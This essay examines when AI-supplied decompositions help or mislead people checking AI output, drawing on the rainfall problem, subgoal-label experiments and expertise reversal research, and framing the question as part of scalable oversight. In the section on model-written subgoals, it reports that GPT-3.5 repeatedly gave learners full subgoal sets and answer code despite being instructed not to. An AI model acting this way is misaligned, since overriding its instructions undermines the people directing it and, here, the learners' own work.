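# When AI-supplied problem decompositions help or mislead human verifiers

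## What a decomposition gives a verifier, and the two kinds of error it can contain

When an AI system solves a hard problem, it often supplies a decomposition along with the answer, such as a numbered plan or a list of subgoals. A decomposition divides a problem or solution into parts, with a rule for combining the parts into the whole. The verifier is the person who must decide whether the output is correct. For example, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues, in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built a tool that splits a data analysis request into subgoals and pairs the code for each one with the assumptions behind it, so that the user can inspect and edit both. A decomposition lets the verifier check a long piece of work part by part, which is usually easier than judging it whole. But a verifier who works this way also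 starts from the AI's division into parts, which may be wrong.

The problem matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one leading approach, which is to split a hard task into subtasks that are easier to evaluate, have people check those, and use their verdicts to judge the main task. The volume of AI output creates a similar need. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and predicts that the amount of output will overwhelm reviewers well before its difficulty does.

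### The verifier's two jobs

A verifier who works through a decomposition has to check both its parts and its structure. Checking the parts means judging whether each listed step does what its label describes. Checking the structure means judging whether the parts, if all correct, settle the original question.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let S be the condition that a correct output must meet, and let s₁, s₂, … sₙ be what each of the n parts must achieve. The output is certain to be correct if

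1. part i achieves sᵢ, for every i from 1 to n, and
2. s₁, s₂, … sₙ, combined by the stated rule, together guarantee S.

A step error is a mistake inside one of the listed parts, and it violates condition 1. A structural error violates condition 2 and is a mistake in the decomposition itself: a missing part, a wrong split, a hidden assumption or a bad rule for combining the parts. Establishing condition 1 does not establish condition 2, so a verifier who only checks the listed parts, even flawlessly, will accept every output whose only fault is a missing part.

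### The rainfall problem

The rainfall problem, which Elliot Soloway and colleagues introduced to computing education in the early 1980s, is small enough to show both kinds of error in full. In the best-known variant, a program reads daily rainfall figures until it reaches an end marker such as 99999, then prints the average of the non-negative numbers before the marker. The program should ignore negative numbers because they are faulty readings.

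Suppose a model offers four subgoals (read until 99999, sum, count, divide) and writes this program:

```
total = 0
count = 0
number = int(input())
while number != 99999:        # 1. read until 99999
    total = total + number    # 2. sum
    count = count + 1         # 3. count
    number = int(input())
print(total / count)          # 4. divide
```

A verifier who checks the four labels one at a time will find nothing wrong. The loop stops at 99999, the total and the count are correct for the numbers read, and the last line divides one by the other. But for the input 4, −1, 8, 99999, the right answer is (4 + 8)/2 = 6, and the program prints (4 − 1 + 8)/3 = 11/3, about 3.67, because it lacks a step that skips negatives. It also doesn't handle an empty record, so if 99999 comes first, it divides zero by zero and crashes. The two gaps interact. For the input −1, 99999, the program prints an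 average rainfall of −1, but if somebody adds only the missing skip, the count stays at zero and the program crashes.

A complete decomposition adds "ignore negative numbers" and "handle the case of no valid readings" to the same four subgoals. If the program carries out all of them correctly except that it starts the count at 1 instead of 0, then for 4, −1, 8, 99999 the total is 12, the count is 3, and the program prints 4. This step error makes the answer just as wrong, but the verifier can find it by checking the "count" subgoal, where two valid readings have produced a count of 3.

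Ordinary test data would reveal the wrong count immediately but not the missing skip. For 4, 8, 99999, the program with the wrong count prints 4, while the four-subgoal program correctly prints 6. *BugSpotter* (2024), which describes a tool that generates debugging exercises, includes a similarly hidden error. Its faulty rainfall function has no branch for a record without valid readings, but on the readings 1, 2 and 3 it prints 2.00, as the correct function does.

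The example is fairly realistic. In *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?*, Seppälä, Ihantola and Sorva (2015) checked the solutions of 508 students in introductory courses at three Finnish universities against the six subgoals. The table gives the share of solutions in which the code for each subgoal was missing or faulty.

| Subgoal | In the four-part version? | Aalto | Helsinki | Tampere |
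|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle no valid readings | No | 44.4% | 25.5% | 23.6% |
| Ignore negatives | No | 17.2% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Read until the end marker | Yes | 9.3% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| Count | Yes | 3.3% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Sum | Yes | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Average | Yes | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

The four-part version includes the subgoals that students rarely get wrong but omits the two that cause most of the bugs. Although the students had a sample run that included a negative number, about a quarter of those at Helsinki still mishandled or forgot negatives. These figures come from people writing programs, so they don't show what a verifier would overlook. They do suggest that a decomposition is most likely to omit the special cases, which ordinary inputs never trigger.

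### Where the line between the two errors falls

Whether a bug counts as a step error or a structural error depends partly on how the steps are worded. If the second label were "sum the valid readings", the program above would contain a step error even with its code unchanged, because the code adds −1 to the total. A verifier checking the parts would then have a fair chance of noticing the bug.

Even with a fixed list of parts, people can disagree about which part a bug belongs to. Three members of the Finnish team independently sorted the bugs in 30 student programs by subgoal, and their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 1 means full agreement. After they discussed their differences, their agreement on 30 new programs was 0.66. These researchers knew the problem well and had settled on the six subgoals in advance, so a verifier with an unfamiliar decomposition of a much larger program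 will probably have some trouble tracing a wrong answer to its source.

A structural error also exists only relative to a task. *Expert Programming Knowledge*, a study of the stock solutions that experienced programmers remember, includes a short Pascal program that reads numbers until it reaches 99999, sums and counts them, and divides to get the average, with no test for negatives. The program is correct because its purpose is to average whatever numbers come in, but it would be missing a step if the task required such a test. A verifier can't detect that kind of omission from the code or the four labels alone, and has to compare the decomposition with the original problem statement.

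The same study includes a second version of the program that shows the opposite hazard. Its loop wrongly adds the marker 99999 to the total and counts it as a reading, but the total and the count start from unusual values that exactly cancel the mistake, so the program gives the right average even though the starting values and the loop each look wrong on their own. Conditions 1 and 2 guarantee a correct output, but an output can be correct without them. A verifier who rejects this program because of a bad part raises a false alarm about its result, though perhaps a fair criticism of its style.

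Structural errors include more than missing parts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-written plans for writing tasks, also lists unnecessary steps and steps in an illogical order, and notes that nobody has yet fully classified plan errors. Misordering is a fault in the rule of combination. A rainfall program that divides before it has finished reading may give a useless answer even if all six of its parts are sound. The rule can fail in subtler ways when the parts are pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each support the claim that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, a reader who counts them as ten independent reasons will be far too confident, even if no single paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues call this an aggregation-level failure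 and distinguish it from output-level failures, which are errors in the individual papers. Their distinction is close to the one between structural and step errors.

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models produce plans with serious faults by asking twelve models for plans for everyday tasks from the how-to site wikiHow. One small model, asked how to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour, gave instructions to measure the flour, sift it several times and store it in an airtight container. Each step is easy to follow, but the plan leaves out the essential step of replacing some of the flour with cornstarch. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced plans free of critical failures 92.1% of the time, so roughly one in thirteen of its plans had a fault serious enough to defeat the purpose. Not all of those faults are missing steps, and the figure is approximate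 because it comes from an automated judge that matched the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a test sample.

### Why a decomposition helps at all: cognitive load

The usual explanation for why a decomposition helps is that it reduces cognitive load, the demand a task puts on working memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, and *Towards theoretically understanding how long-term memory semantics can support working memory performance* gives the common estimate of its capacity as three to five chunks. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, add that the limit applies to new information and more or less disappears for organised knowledge that a person already has in long-term memory. Load depends on how many elements the person must consider together. A long list of unrelated facts is tedious, but a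 reader can take the facts one at a time. A loop whose total, count and stopping condition all depend on one another is harder, because the reader must keep all three in mind at once.

Some of the load comes from the material itself, given what the reader already knows, and some from its layout. A good decomposition can reduce the load from layout by showing the reader where one operation ends and the next begins. It can also prompt chunking, which Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory?*, define as recoding smaller units of information into larger, familiar ones. In four experiments, they found that chunks improved recall of the chunked material and, when the chunk came early, of other items on the same list. They conclude that a compact representation from long-term memory replaces the separate elements and frees capacity for whatever comes next.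 For example, a programmer can recognise the lines that set a total to zero and then add each number to it as one familiar unit, a running total, and so have capacity left to consider negative numbers.

The word "familiar" is important there, because a label can only call up a chunk the reader already has. For someone who has never come across a running total, the phrase is probably one more thing to hold in mind.

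There is also reason to expect a decomposition to reduce the verifier's load more when checking the parts than when checking the structure. Teachers sometimes reduce load by presenting the elements of a complex topic in isolation first and adding the connections later, a method that Sweller and colleagues list among the theory's established effects. A decomposition puts finished work into much the same isolated form, so the verifier can check the parts while considering only a few elements at a time. Checking the structure requires the connections, so the verifier must keep the problem statement and all the parts in view together. In the rainfall case, the verifier must notice that the word "non-negative" in the problem has no counterpart in any of the four labels. The theory does not establish how large this difference is for people checking AI output.

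### Learning and checking are different outcomes

Much of the research on supplied structure comes from education. Students typically study worked examples (problems shown with their full solutions) in which subgoal labels, short phrases naming the purpose of a group of steps, supply the structure. These studies measure how well people solve problems afterwards. For example, *Reducing withdrawal and failure rates in introductory programming*, by Margulieux, Morrison and Decker, followed 265 students through a semester and recorded quiz scores, exam scores and how many dropped or failed the course.

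Studies of verification need other measures. The central one is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that verifiers reject, but it means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs they reject. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong. A verifier who accepts every program is right 80% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. One who rejects every program catches all 20 wrong ones but is no more useful, because they also reject all 80 correct ones. Studies also need to measure time, since decompositions are partly meant to save it, and confidence, since a decomposition that makes people more confident without making them more accurate does harm.

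A finding about learning does not necessarily apply to these measures. Students in a worked-example study normally see a solution that the teacher vouches for, and they try to absorb its structure so they can reuse it later without the labels. A verifier has the labels in view throughout and has to doubt them. Labels that make a structure easy to remember are good for teaching when the structure is sound. If the structure lacks a part, the same labels could make the gap harder to notice, and quiz scores would not measure that effect.

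The two outcomes are still connected, because people use what they know to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI assistance were worse at reading and debugging code afterwards. A decomposition that helps with one check might therefore teach the verifier something useful for the next, or let them avoid learning it.

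Reports of ease need the same caution as quiz scores. In the data-analysis study, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 18 people use two decomposition tools and an ordinary conversational one, and the participants found verification easier with the decompositions. That ease is useful, especially for people who would otherwise skip the check. But it doesn't measure how many errors people catch, and a plan with a missing step may well feel even easier to verify because there are fewer steps to check.

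## Subgoal labels and worked examples in programming courses

Programming teachers supplied problem decompositions long before language models did. Experiments with subgoal labels show that a supplied decomposition can help people understand a solution, though less reliably than the first results suggested.

### How a label should work

Richard Catrambone, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, developed the subgoal learning model in the 1990s, mostly with statistics problems. Margulieux, Catrambone and Guzdial (2016) summarise the idea in *Employing Subgoals in Computer Programming Education*. Novices who study a worked example tend to notice its surface features, such as the ramp in a physics problem, and miss the law that solves it. They learn the steps of that one example and get stuck when a new problem needs different ones. The subgoals for a given type of problem mostly stay the same, even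 when the steps that achieve them change.

*Varying Effects of Subgoal Labeled Expository Text in Programming, Chemistry, and Statistics* (Margulieux, Catrambone and Schaeffer, 2018) includes a problem in which 243 people rented 104 different videos from a shop, and the student must find the probability that a random video was rented exactly four times. The solution first divides 243 by 104 to get 2.34. A student could easily remember this step as "divide the customers by the videos", which is useless for a later test problem about life insurance. The label "calculate average frequency" gives the purpose of the division. A student who has learned that purpose can see that the insurance problem doesn't need the division, because it already states an average of three deaths a year.

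Labels in programming work the same way. The first worked example in Morrison, Margulieux and Decker, in *The Curious Case of Loops*, calculates a waiter's average tip. This is a condensed Python version, with only the first four of the eight tips and with the researchers' labels as comments:

```
# Define and initialise variables
tips = [15.00, 5.50, 6.75, 10.00]
total = 0
# Initialise the loop
i = 0
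# Determine the loop condition
while i < len(tips):
    # Process the body of the loop
    total = total + tips[i]
    # Update the loop
    i = i + 1
# Determine the results
print(total / len(tips))
```

The labels group the lines and describe each group's purpose without mentioning restaurants, so the same six labels would fit a program that averages rainfall. The original materials also split writing the loop condition into two steps. The student first decides when the loop should stop (at the end of the list), then reverses that to get the condition for continuing. An experienced programmer writes `i < len(tips)` without noticing the two steps.

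The same headings also recur across examples, which should lead students to compare the examples. In the tip program, "update the loop" means adding 1 to a position. In one loop of a later example about prime numbers, it means subtracting 1 from a divisor. A student who wonders why both lines have the same heading is engaging in what psychologists call self-explanation, which means working out for oneself why a step is there. Morrison and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% of learners or fewer did this without a prompt.

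Writing good labels takes some effort because experts have often forgotten that they perform the steps. For their semester-long course study, Margulieux and colleagues used a procedure in which an expert solves problems aloud while an analyst questions every step the expert puts down to intuition. The procedure split reading an "if" statement, which an instructor would probably treat as one step, into three: working out which lines belong together, deciding whether the condition is true, and following the correct branch. The analyst continues until she can solve any new problem of that type using just the list of steps and the necessary facts. This is quite a strong test for structural errors, since a missing step should leave her stuck.

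### The App Inventor experiments

Margulieux, Catrambone and Guzdial ran three experiments with App Inventor, a tool for building phone apps by dragging blocks of code into place. Participants learned from the same video and written instructions, except that half of them had versions with subgoal labels. Everyone then had to add or change features in an app without looking back at the instructions.

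In the first experiment, with 40 undergraduates, the labelled group got 28.1 of 46 solution parts right on average and the unlabelled group got 20.6. The effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, was about 1.1. By convention, 0.8 is already large. The labelled group was still ahead a week later, and it finished the tests 11% faster.

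One task required students to define a variable to hold a list. Everyone had done this correctly while following the instructions, but on the test about 60% of the labelled group remembered to do it, compared with about 10% of the others. The labels may have helped students see the structure of the program. But one label was "define variable", so the labelled group may simply have read the phrase more often.

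To find out which, the researchers asked 12 more students to think aloud while they solved the problems. The six with labels made 187 relevant comments and the six without made 76. Only the students with labels drew general conclusions about how the tool worked. They also dragged out an average of 18.8 blocks, compared with 49.9 for the others, which suggests less trial and error. These results fit the idea that they had learned a structure, although labels might just give people more words to describe what they are doing.

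The third experiment had the largest effect and the weakest controls. Among 18 schoolteachers who studied online, those given subgoal labels got 83% of the parts right and those without got 46% (d ≈ 2). The true effect is probably smaller, because each group had only nine people, a third of the teachers who started had dropped out by the end of the second session, and nobody could check whether the rest looked at the instructions during the tests.

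### Mixed results with loops

Beginners don't have to type code in App Inventor. *Subgoals, Context, and Worked Examples in Learning Computing Problem Solving* (Morrison, Margulieux and Guzdial, 2015) moved to written code and did not find the expected gains from supplied labels.

Students in the study learned to write while loops from three worked examples, each followed by a practice problem. A third of the students saw no subgoal labels, a third saw labels written by experts, and a third were given blank spaces to write their own. The researchers also varied the practice problems. Half of the students repeated the example with new numbers, such as averaging Saturday's tips after averaging Friday's. The other half used the same procedure in a new setting, such as averaging rainfall. All the students then wrote four new programs, for a maximum of 44 points.

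The analysis covered 66 students, 11 in each of six groups. Students who received labels and practised in a new setting averaged 25.5 points, among the best results. But those who received the same labels and practised in the same setting averaged only 12.1, below the 18.1 of students who had the same practice but no labels. The researchers considered whether the students with labels had copied from the example, but their typed answers didn't look copied. Their best guess was that these students were overconfident because the example could serve as a line-by-line guide and the labels explained every part of it. The students may have felt they understood the procedure and put in less effort.

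The experiment didn't measure confidence, so this is speculation. But it is worth taking seriously because a person reading an AI system's labelled solution is in a similar position, with everything already explained.

With 11 students per group, the result could also have been a fluke. *The Curious Case of Loops* pools this experiment with two repeats at other universities, for 220 students in total. The table shows the differences in average score, again out of 44.

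| Comparison | Practice in the same setting | Practice in a new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied labels against none | −1.6 (d = 0.10) | +7.6 (d = 0.59) |
| Own labels against none | +4.8 (d = 0.37) | +1.5 (d = 0.11) |
| Own labels against supplied | +6.4 (d = 0.44) | −6.1 (d = 0.47) |

The large deficit from 2015 nearly disappeared, but supplied labels still didn't help students who practised in the same setting. They did help students who practised in a new one, by a medium amount. Morrison and colleagues report two statistically significant differences: this 7.6-point gain (p = 0.01) and a 6.4-point advantage for writing one's own labels in the same setting (p = 0.02). The second p-value looks too low, because the standard error they give for that comparison, 3.52 points, would put p at about 0.07. The evidence that supplied labels help in a new setting is therefore reasonably good,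 but the evidence for writing one's own in the same setting is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

The pooled data also raise a problem for the usual explanation that labels work by reducing cognitive load, because students with labels reported about as much load as everyone else. The questionnaire may be too crude to pick up a difference, as the researchers suggested in 2015. The labels didn't save time either. Among students who practised in the same setting, those with supplied labels took 72 minutes on average to finish the whole session, and those without labels took 52. These results give little support to the idea that a labelled solution is automatically quicker or easier to work through.

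### Receiving a label and producing one

Students can accept a label they are given without reading the code underneath, but to write their own they must look at the lines and decide what those lines accomplish. Writing labels should therefore lead to more self-explanation, though students may also get the purpose wrong.

In *Training Learners to Self-Explain*, Margulieux, Morrison and colleagues (2016) looked at the labels that 40 students wrote. These students came from the first two of the three pooled loop experiments, so this is a closer look at the same data, not a further replication. All of them had first practised writing labels for simple algebra. Even so, 27 wrote labels tied to the example, such as "Create variable of tip values", and only 13 wrote general ones, such as "Create variables".

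The kind of label made a difference only for students who practised in a new setting. Among them, the eight with general labels averaged 31.4 points, higher than any of the six main groups, while the 12 with specific labels averaged 12.1, about the same as students who had the same kind of practice but no labels. The specific labels presumably didn't help much because they described one setting, such as tips, and the next problem was set in another, such as rain.

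Students with higher grades were more likely to write general labels, so the 19-point difference may partly reflect who already understood loops. Trying to write labels also wore some people out. In the 2015 experiment, the group that wrote labels and practised in a new setting lost more people than any other, and only six of its 11 members completed the final test.

Morrison and colleagues cite a later study in which students who wrote their own labels did better if they received either feedback on the labels or hints about which steps matched across examples, but receiving both didn't help. Catrambone had earlier replaced meaningful labels with uninformative symbols such as Ω, which mark a group of steps but leave the reader to work out its purpose. The symbols worked better than ordinary labels for learners who already knew enough to supply the explanation. Verifiers could likewise write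 their own breakdown before reading the AI system's, although these experiments suggest that some would write a poor one.

### A semester with labels

All of these experiments lasted a few hours at most. In the course study, Margulieux and colleagues used labelled examples in two sections of an introductory Java course (120 students) and ordinary examples in three others (145 students). The labelled examples appeared in five of the 15 weeks, when the class met a new kind of problem.

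On quizzes given within a week of each new topic, the labelled sections averaged 48% and the others 41% (d = 0.44). The quizzes also asked students to explain in plain English how they would solve a problem, and the researchers graded these answers on a five-level scale without knowing which section a student was in. On the first quiz, 68% of the labelled group's answers reached the top two levels, which required connecting the parts of a solution, compared with 37% of the control group's. The fourth quiz showed a similar gap. On nested loops the labelled group did slightly worse, 12% against 19%, but the graders never agreed well enough on those answers for the comparison to be reliable.

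Most of the advantage had gone by the exams. The labelled sections averaged 75% and the others 72%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But fewer students in the labelled sections did very badly. In those sections, 10% of students took only one or two of the four exams, compared with 20% in the other sections. Another 25% took all four and averaged 70% or less, roughly the failing line, compared with 44% in the other sections.

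These results conflict less than they seem to, because the exam averages leave out skipped exams. If labels kept some struggling students in the course, those students would have pulled down the labelled group's average. When the researchers counted a skipped exam as zero, the labelled group was ahead by 12 points out of 200, a small but statistically significant difference.

Students chose their own sections, so the study was not a randomised experiment, although the two groups were similar on many background measures. Morrison, who helped write the labels, also taught both labelled sections, and an experienced teacher who believes in her materials could produce some of these gains without the labels. The most cautious reading is that labels help people get started with an unfamiliar procedure, and that many students eventually learn it without them.

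### Statistics and chemistry

Subgoal labels in worked examples have also helped students outside programming, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on something peculiar to code. Margulieux and colleagues tested them on 120 students learning a statistics procedure and 120 learning a chemistry one. In statistics, students with labelled examples scored 9.5 out of 17 and the rest scored 7.3. In chemistry, the scores were 11.4 and 9.6 out of 15. Both effects were medium-sized, with d between 0.5 and 0.6.

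Students usually get a general description of a method along with a worked example, and either can have subgoal labels. The effect of labelling the description varied by subject. In statistics, it made no difference. In chemistry, it helped whether or not the example was labelled. In two earlier programming experiments by Margulieux and Catrambone, it helped only if the example had the same labels. The programming procedure was the most complicated of the three and used an unfamiliar tool, so students may have needed matching labels to connect the description with the example. The researchers had expected the same pattern in all three subjects and describe this explanation as speculation after the fact.

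In one programming experiment, participants could keep the instructions in front of them while they solved new problems, much as a verifier can keep looking at an AI system's plan. Labels on the worked example alone gave no benefit, and only participants who had matching labels in the description and the example did better than the rest. So part of the benefit in other studies may come from helping people remember a solution they can no longer see, which verifiers seldom need to do. The result also suggests that an AI system should use the same subgoal names in its explanation as in its code.

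### Subgoals written by language models

Expert analysis is slow, so researchers have tried having language models write or discuss the subgoals. *One Step at a Time* (Birillo, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes a hint system for students learning Kotlin. The system uses GPT-4 to break a task into an ordered list of subgoals, then generates code and a short text for the next one.

GPT-4 tended to write subgoals too broad to serve as single hints, so the researchers told it to produce at least six. That fixed the breadth, but on easy tasks the model padded the list with advice such as "read the task carefully" and "save the file". The researchers then had the model label whether each subgoal involved code, and removed those that didn't. In a classroom test, 14 students from two universities found the hints useful. But they saw one hint at a time rather than the whole list, so their opinions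 are weak evidence of the decomposition's quality.

The padding is a minor nuisance for a student, but it means the number of steps in a model's plan may depend as much on the prompt as on the problem. A verifier who takes a long list as a sign of thoroughness could be counting steps the model added to reach a quota.

A model can also help people refine their own subgoals. In *Learning from Teaching Assistants to Program with Subgoals*, Lee, Myung and colleagues (2023) had 20 novices in Korea plan and write programs with help from either a human teaching assistant or GPT-3.5. The model gave more detailed feedback on the plans. When one learner proposed to "check if the word is a palindrome", the model split this into reversing the word and comparing the two versions. A human assistant accepted a much vaguer subgoal, which involved removing every number divisible by a square, and left the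 difficulties for the coding stage.

But although the model was instructed to let learners find the subgoals themselves, it volunteered a complete set 37 times, which the human assistants never did. It also supplied answer code 175 times, compared with 53 for the humans. Complete beginners finished a task in about half the time with the model (31.5 minutes against 59.8), with no significant difference in scores, but they rated it less helpful for learning to program. One of them explained that the model had written most of the code. In terms of the loop experiments, these learners often received a structure they were supposed to produce themselves.

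Both studies used models that are several generations old, and newer models probably choose the size of their steps better. But newer models still sometimes leave out essential steps, as Rahmani and colleagues found in plans for everyday tasks. In the expert procedure, someone checks for such gaps by using the list to solve new problems. A model asked to write a plan normally skips that test.

### What carries over to checking

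A verifier has to understand a solution before judging it. The course study suggests that labels can help people explain how the parts of a solution fit together, so they might also help people who check unfamiliar kinds of work. But the supplied labels were correct, and none of these experiments asked anyone to find an error in a labelled solution.

The multiple-choice test at the end of the loop experiments was the closest to a checking task. One question asked which of three pieces of code would add up a list. Students had to reject the first, which never moves on to the next number and so runs forever, and the second, which starts beyond the end of the list. Labels made no significant difference to scores on the test, which averaged 2.4 out of 5. Morrison and colleagues discounted the result because even students who should have done well scored badly, and they suspect that following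 code is a different skill from writing it. A test with only five questions can't show that labels are useless for checking, but there was no sign that they help.

The same materials contain some errors. In the final puzzle, students put the lines of a program in order to solve a version of the rainfall problem. The task is to average only the positive readings, but the supplied code also counts the zeros. With the puzzle's data, it would print 19/7, about 2.71, instead of 19/4, or 4.75, the correct answer to the task as written.

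In the worked example on prime numbers, the program is supposed to count the primes between 1 and 100. It begins with `count = 3`, and a note explains that 1, 2 and 3 are all prime. But 1 is not prime, so the program arrives at 26 instead of 25. The error probably made no difference to what anyone learned about loops, and every group worked from the same code. But it shows how little protection a correct label gives. The line belongs under "define and initialise variables", and a reader who checks it against that heading will find that it does both, even though the starting value is wrong.

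## Expertise reversal: who gains from a supplied structure

Most people in the subgoal experiments were new to the material. Guidance that helps novices helps more knowledgeable learners less, or even harms them, an effect psychologists call expertise reversal. For example, someone who already knows a method often learns less from a fully explained solution than from working alone. This research is about learning, but its explanation of how people use a supplied structure also suggests which verifiers will notice a faulty structure.

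### How the same structure helps one reader and hinders another

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains the effect in terms of schemas, the organised knowledge in long-term memory that lets a person recognise a type of problem and recall how to deal with it. On a complex task, a schema directs a person's attention and guides their choice of the next step. People without a schema have to search by trial and error, which uses up the working memory they need for learning. A worked solution can substitute for the missing schema by showing them what to do next.

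A problem from Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues (2006), in *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, shows why the same solution can get in an expert's way. An aquarium pump with a resistance of 20 ohms and a light with a resistance of 40 ohms run in parallel from a 5-volt battery, and the student has to find the total resistance. The course taught a method with three labelled steps:

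1. Each device gets the full 5 volts, so the currents are 5/20 = 0.25 amperes and 5/40 = 0.125 amperes.
2. The total current is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 amperes.
3. The total resistance is 5/0.375, or about 13.3 ohms.

A student who has never analysed a circuit can follow these steps and gradually build a schema from them. A student who knows the reciprocal rule, 1/R = 1/20 + 1/40, gets the same answer in one line without using the voltage. If she reads the three steps anyway, she has to work out why they include the voltage and whether the two methods always agree, which they do because the voltage cancels. That effort teaches her little about finding resistance, which she could already do, and on Kalyuga's account it takes up working memory that she could have spent on something new. Students who know part of the method need guidance only for the rest.

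In this research, an "expert" may be fluent in only one narrow class of tasks. By Kalyuga's definition, even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. Reisslein and colleagues studied 185 students in introductory engineering courses and used a 12-point test to sort them into low and high prior knowledge. Some students saw a solved example before trying a similar problem, while others tried the problem first. Kalyuga calculated that seeing the example first helped the low-knowledge students (d = 0.33) and hindered the high-knowledge ones (d = −0.37). The order made no significant difference across all the students, so its effect was visible only when they were split by prior knowledge.

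### Effort or motivation?

Another possible explanation is that unnecessary help is demotivating. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, explains this with self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and in control of what they do. Support makes a novice feel more competent but may make an expert feel less in control. Complete explanations may also make knowledgeable people passive. Kalyuga discusses a 1996 study by McNamara and colleagues in which readers who knew the subject learned more from a science text with fewer explanations, apparently because they had to fill the gaps themselves. Kalyuga responds that experts in similar studies rated the shorter versions as less demanding, which fits a cognitive load explanation better.

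Which explanation is right matters for checking. If the only problem is the effort of reconciling two structures, a supplied decomposition slows an expert verifier down somewhat. If the problem is boredom or passivity, it could also make the expert miss errors they would have caught alone.

*Expertise reversal effects in writing-to-learn* (Nückles, Hübner and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments that give some support to both sides. In the first, 50 psychology students wrote a journal entry after each weekly seminar, and half of them answered prompts such as "Which main points haven't I understood yet?" Halfway through the term, the prompted group scored 3.95 on a six-point comprehension scale and the other group 3.55. By the end, the scores were 3.51 and 3.56. The prompted students also seem to have lost motivation. Their enjoyment fell from 3.96 to 3.10 on a seven-point scale, while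 the other group's barely changed, and their effort dropped more than the other group's.

The second experiment is harder to explain that way. One class kept all the prompts throughout the term, while in another the researchers removed each prompt once a student was using the strategy without it. At the end, the class with permanent prompts scored lower on comprehension (2.76 against 3.31), even though its students reported more enjoyment (3.59 against 3.05) and more effort (4.24 against 3.27). Self-reported effort is a rough measure, but a lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the lower scores.

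Rey and Buchwald (2011), in *The expertise reversal effect*, directly tested whether cognitive load or motivation better explains the effect. They recruited 104 students with no experience of gradient descent, a mathematical method for finding a minimum by repeatedly stepping downhill, and gave some of them a lesson beforehand to make them relative experts. Everyone then studied animations of the method with or without additional explanatory text. The text improved the novices' test scores and lowered the trained students' scores. Differences in cognitive load accounted for this better than differences in overall motivation, although students' expectations of success, which are part of motivation, partly overlapped with one of the load measures. The evidence therefore favours cognitive load, at least for short lessons. It is less informative about professionals who read AI-written plans all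 day, because their motivation has much more time to decline.

### How large the effect is

Much of the early evidence comes from Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, who followed trainees as they became more skilled instead of comparing beginners with experts. They compared two ways of teaching a technical skill, gave all the trainees the same intensive training over several weeks, and then compared the methods again on harder tasks.

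In one of these studies, published in 2001 with Tuovinen, trade apprentices learned to program the logic controllers that run industrial machinery. Some studied worked examples and others practised on problems. A companion experiment used switching equations, which state in algebra when a circuit is on. For example, L = A(B + C) means the lamp lights when switch A and at least one of B and C are closed. The table shows the results from Kalyuga's review and from two related experiments. A positive number means the method with more guidance worked better.

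| Task | More guidance against less | Effect before training (d) | Effect after training (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller programs | Worked examples against problems | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Switching equations | Worked examples against problems | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Switching equations, separate study | Worked examples against exploration | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Fault-finding with wiring diagrams | Diagram with explanations against diagram alone | 1.89 | −0.88 |

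For controller programs, the advantage of worked examples mostly disappeared but did not reverse. In the companion experiment, examples gave the apprentices no benefit at the start, perhaps because they already knew something about switching equations. After training, they learned more from problems. Each experiment had only 24 people. If they were split evenly between the methods, the margin of error on each effect is about ±0.8, so even the −0.75 could be chance. The case for expertise reversal rests on many small studies that found effects in the same direction.

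The fault-finding result is the most relevant to verification. Beginners were much better at finding faults if they had learned from diagrams with built-in explanations, but after training the plain diagram worked better. The faults were presumably in the circuits, not the explanations, so the task tested what people had learned rather than whether they would doubt the material.

Kalyuga also reviews experiments by Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002) that come close to testing decomposition itself. The experiments compared teaching elements in isolation first with showing all their interactions from the start. In one pair, the isolated version raised novices' scores on questions that required several elements at once (d = 1.13) and lowered those of more knowledgeable learners (d = −0.56). In another pair, it helped novices by a similar amount (d = 0.86) and had almost no effect on more knowledgeable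 learners (d = 0.11). Novices seem to benefit from seeing the parts separately first, even when they will later have to combine them, provided the lesson eventually shows the connections.

*A cornerstone of adaptivity* (Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, 2025) is the largest synthesis, combining 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain reports that students with low prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while students with high prior knowledge learned less with high support (d = −0.428). High support would therefore move an average novice from the middle of the low-support group to about its 69th percentile, and an average knowledgeable student from the middle to about the 33rd.

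The two effects are close to symmetric, differing in size by less than 0.08, which is poor evidence that novices gain more than knowledgeable students lose. The near-symmetry could also depend on where each study divided low from high prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a continuum and the "high" group in one study might count as "low" in another. The reversal was stronger among older students, especially in higher education, and weaker in languages and the humanities.

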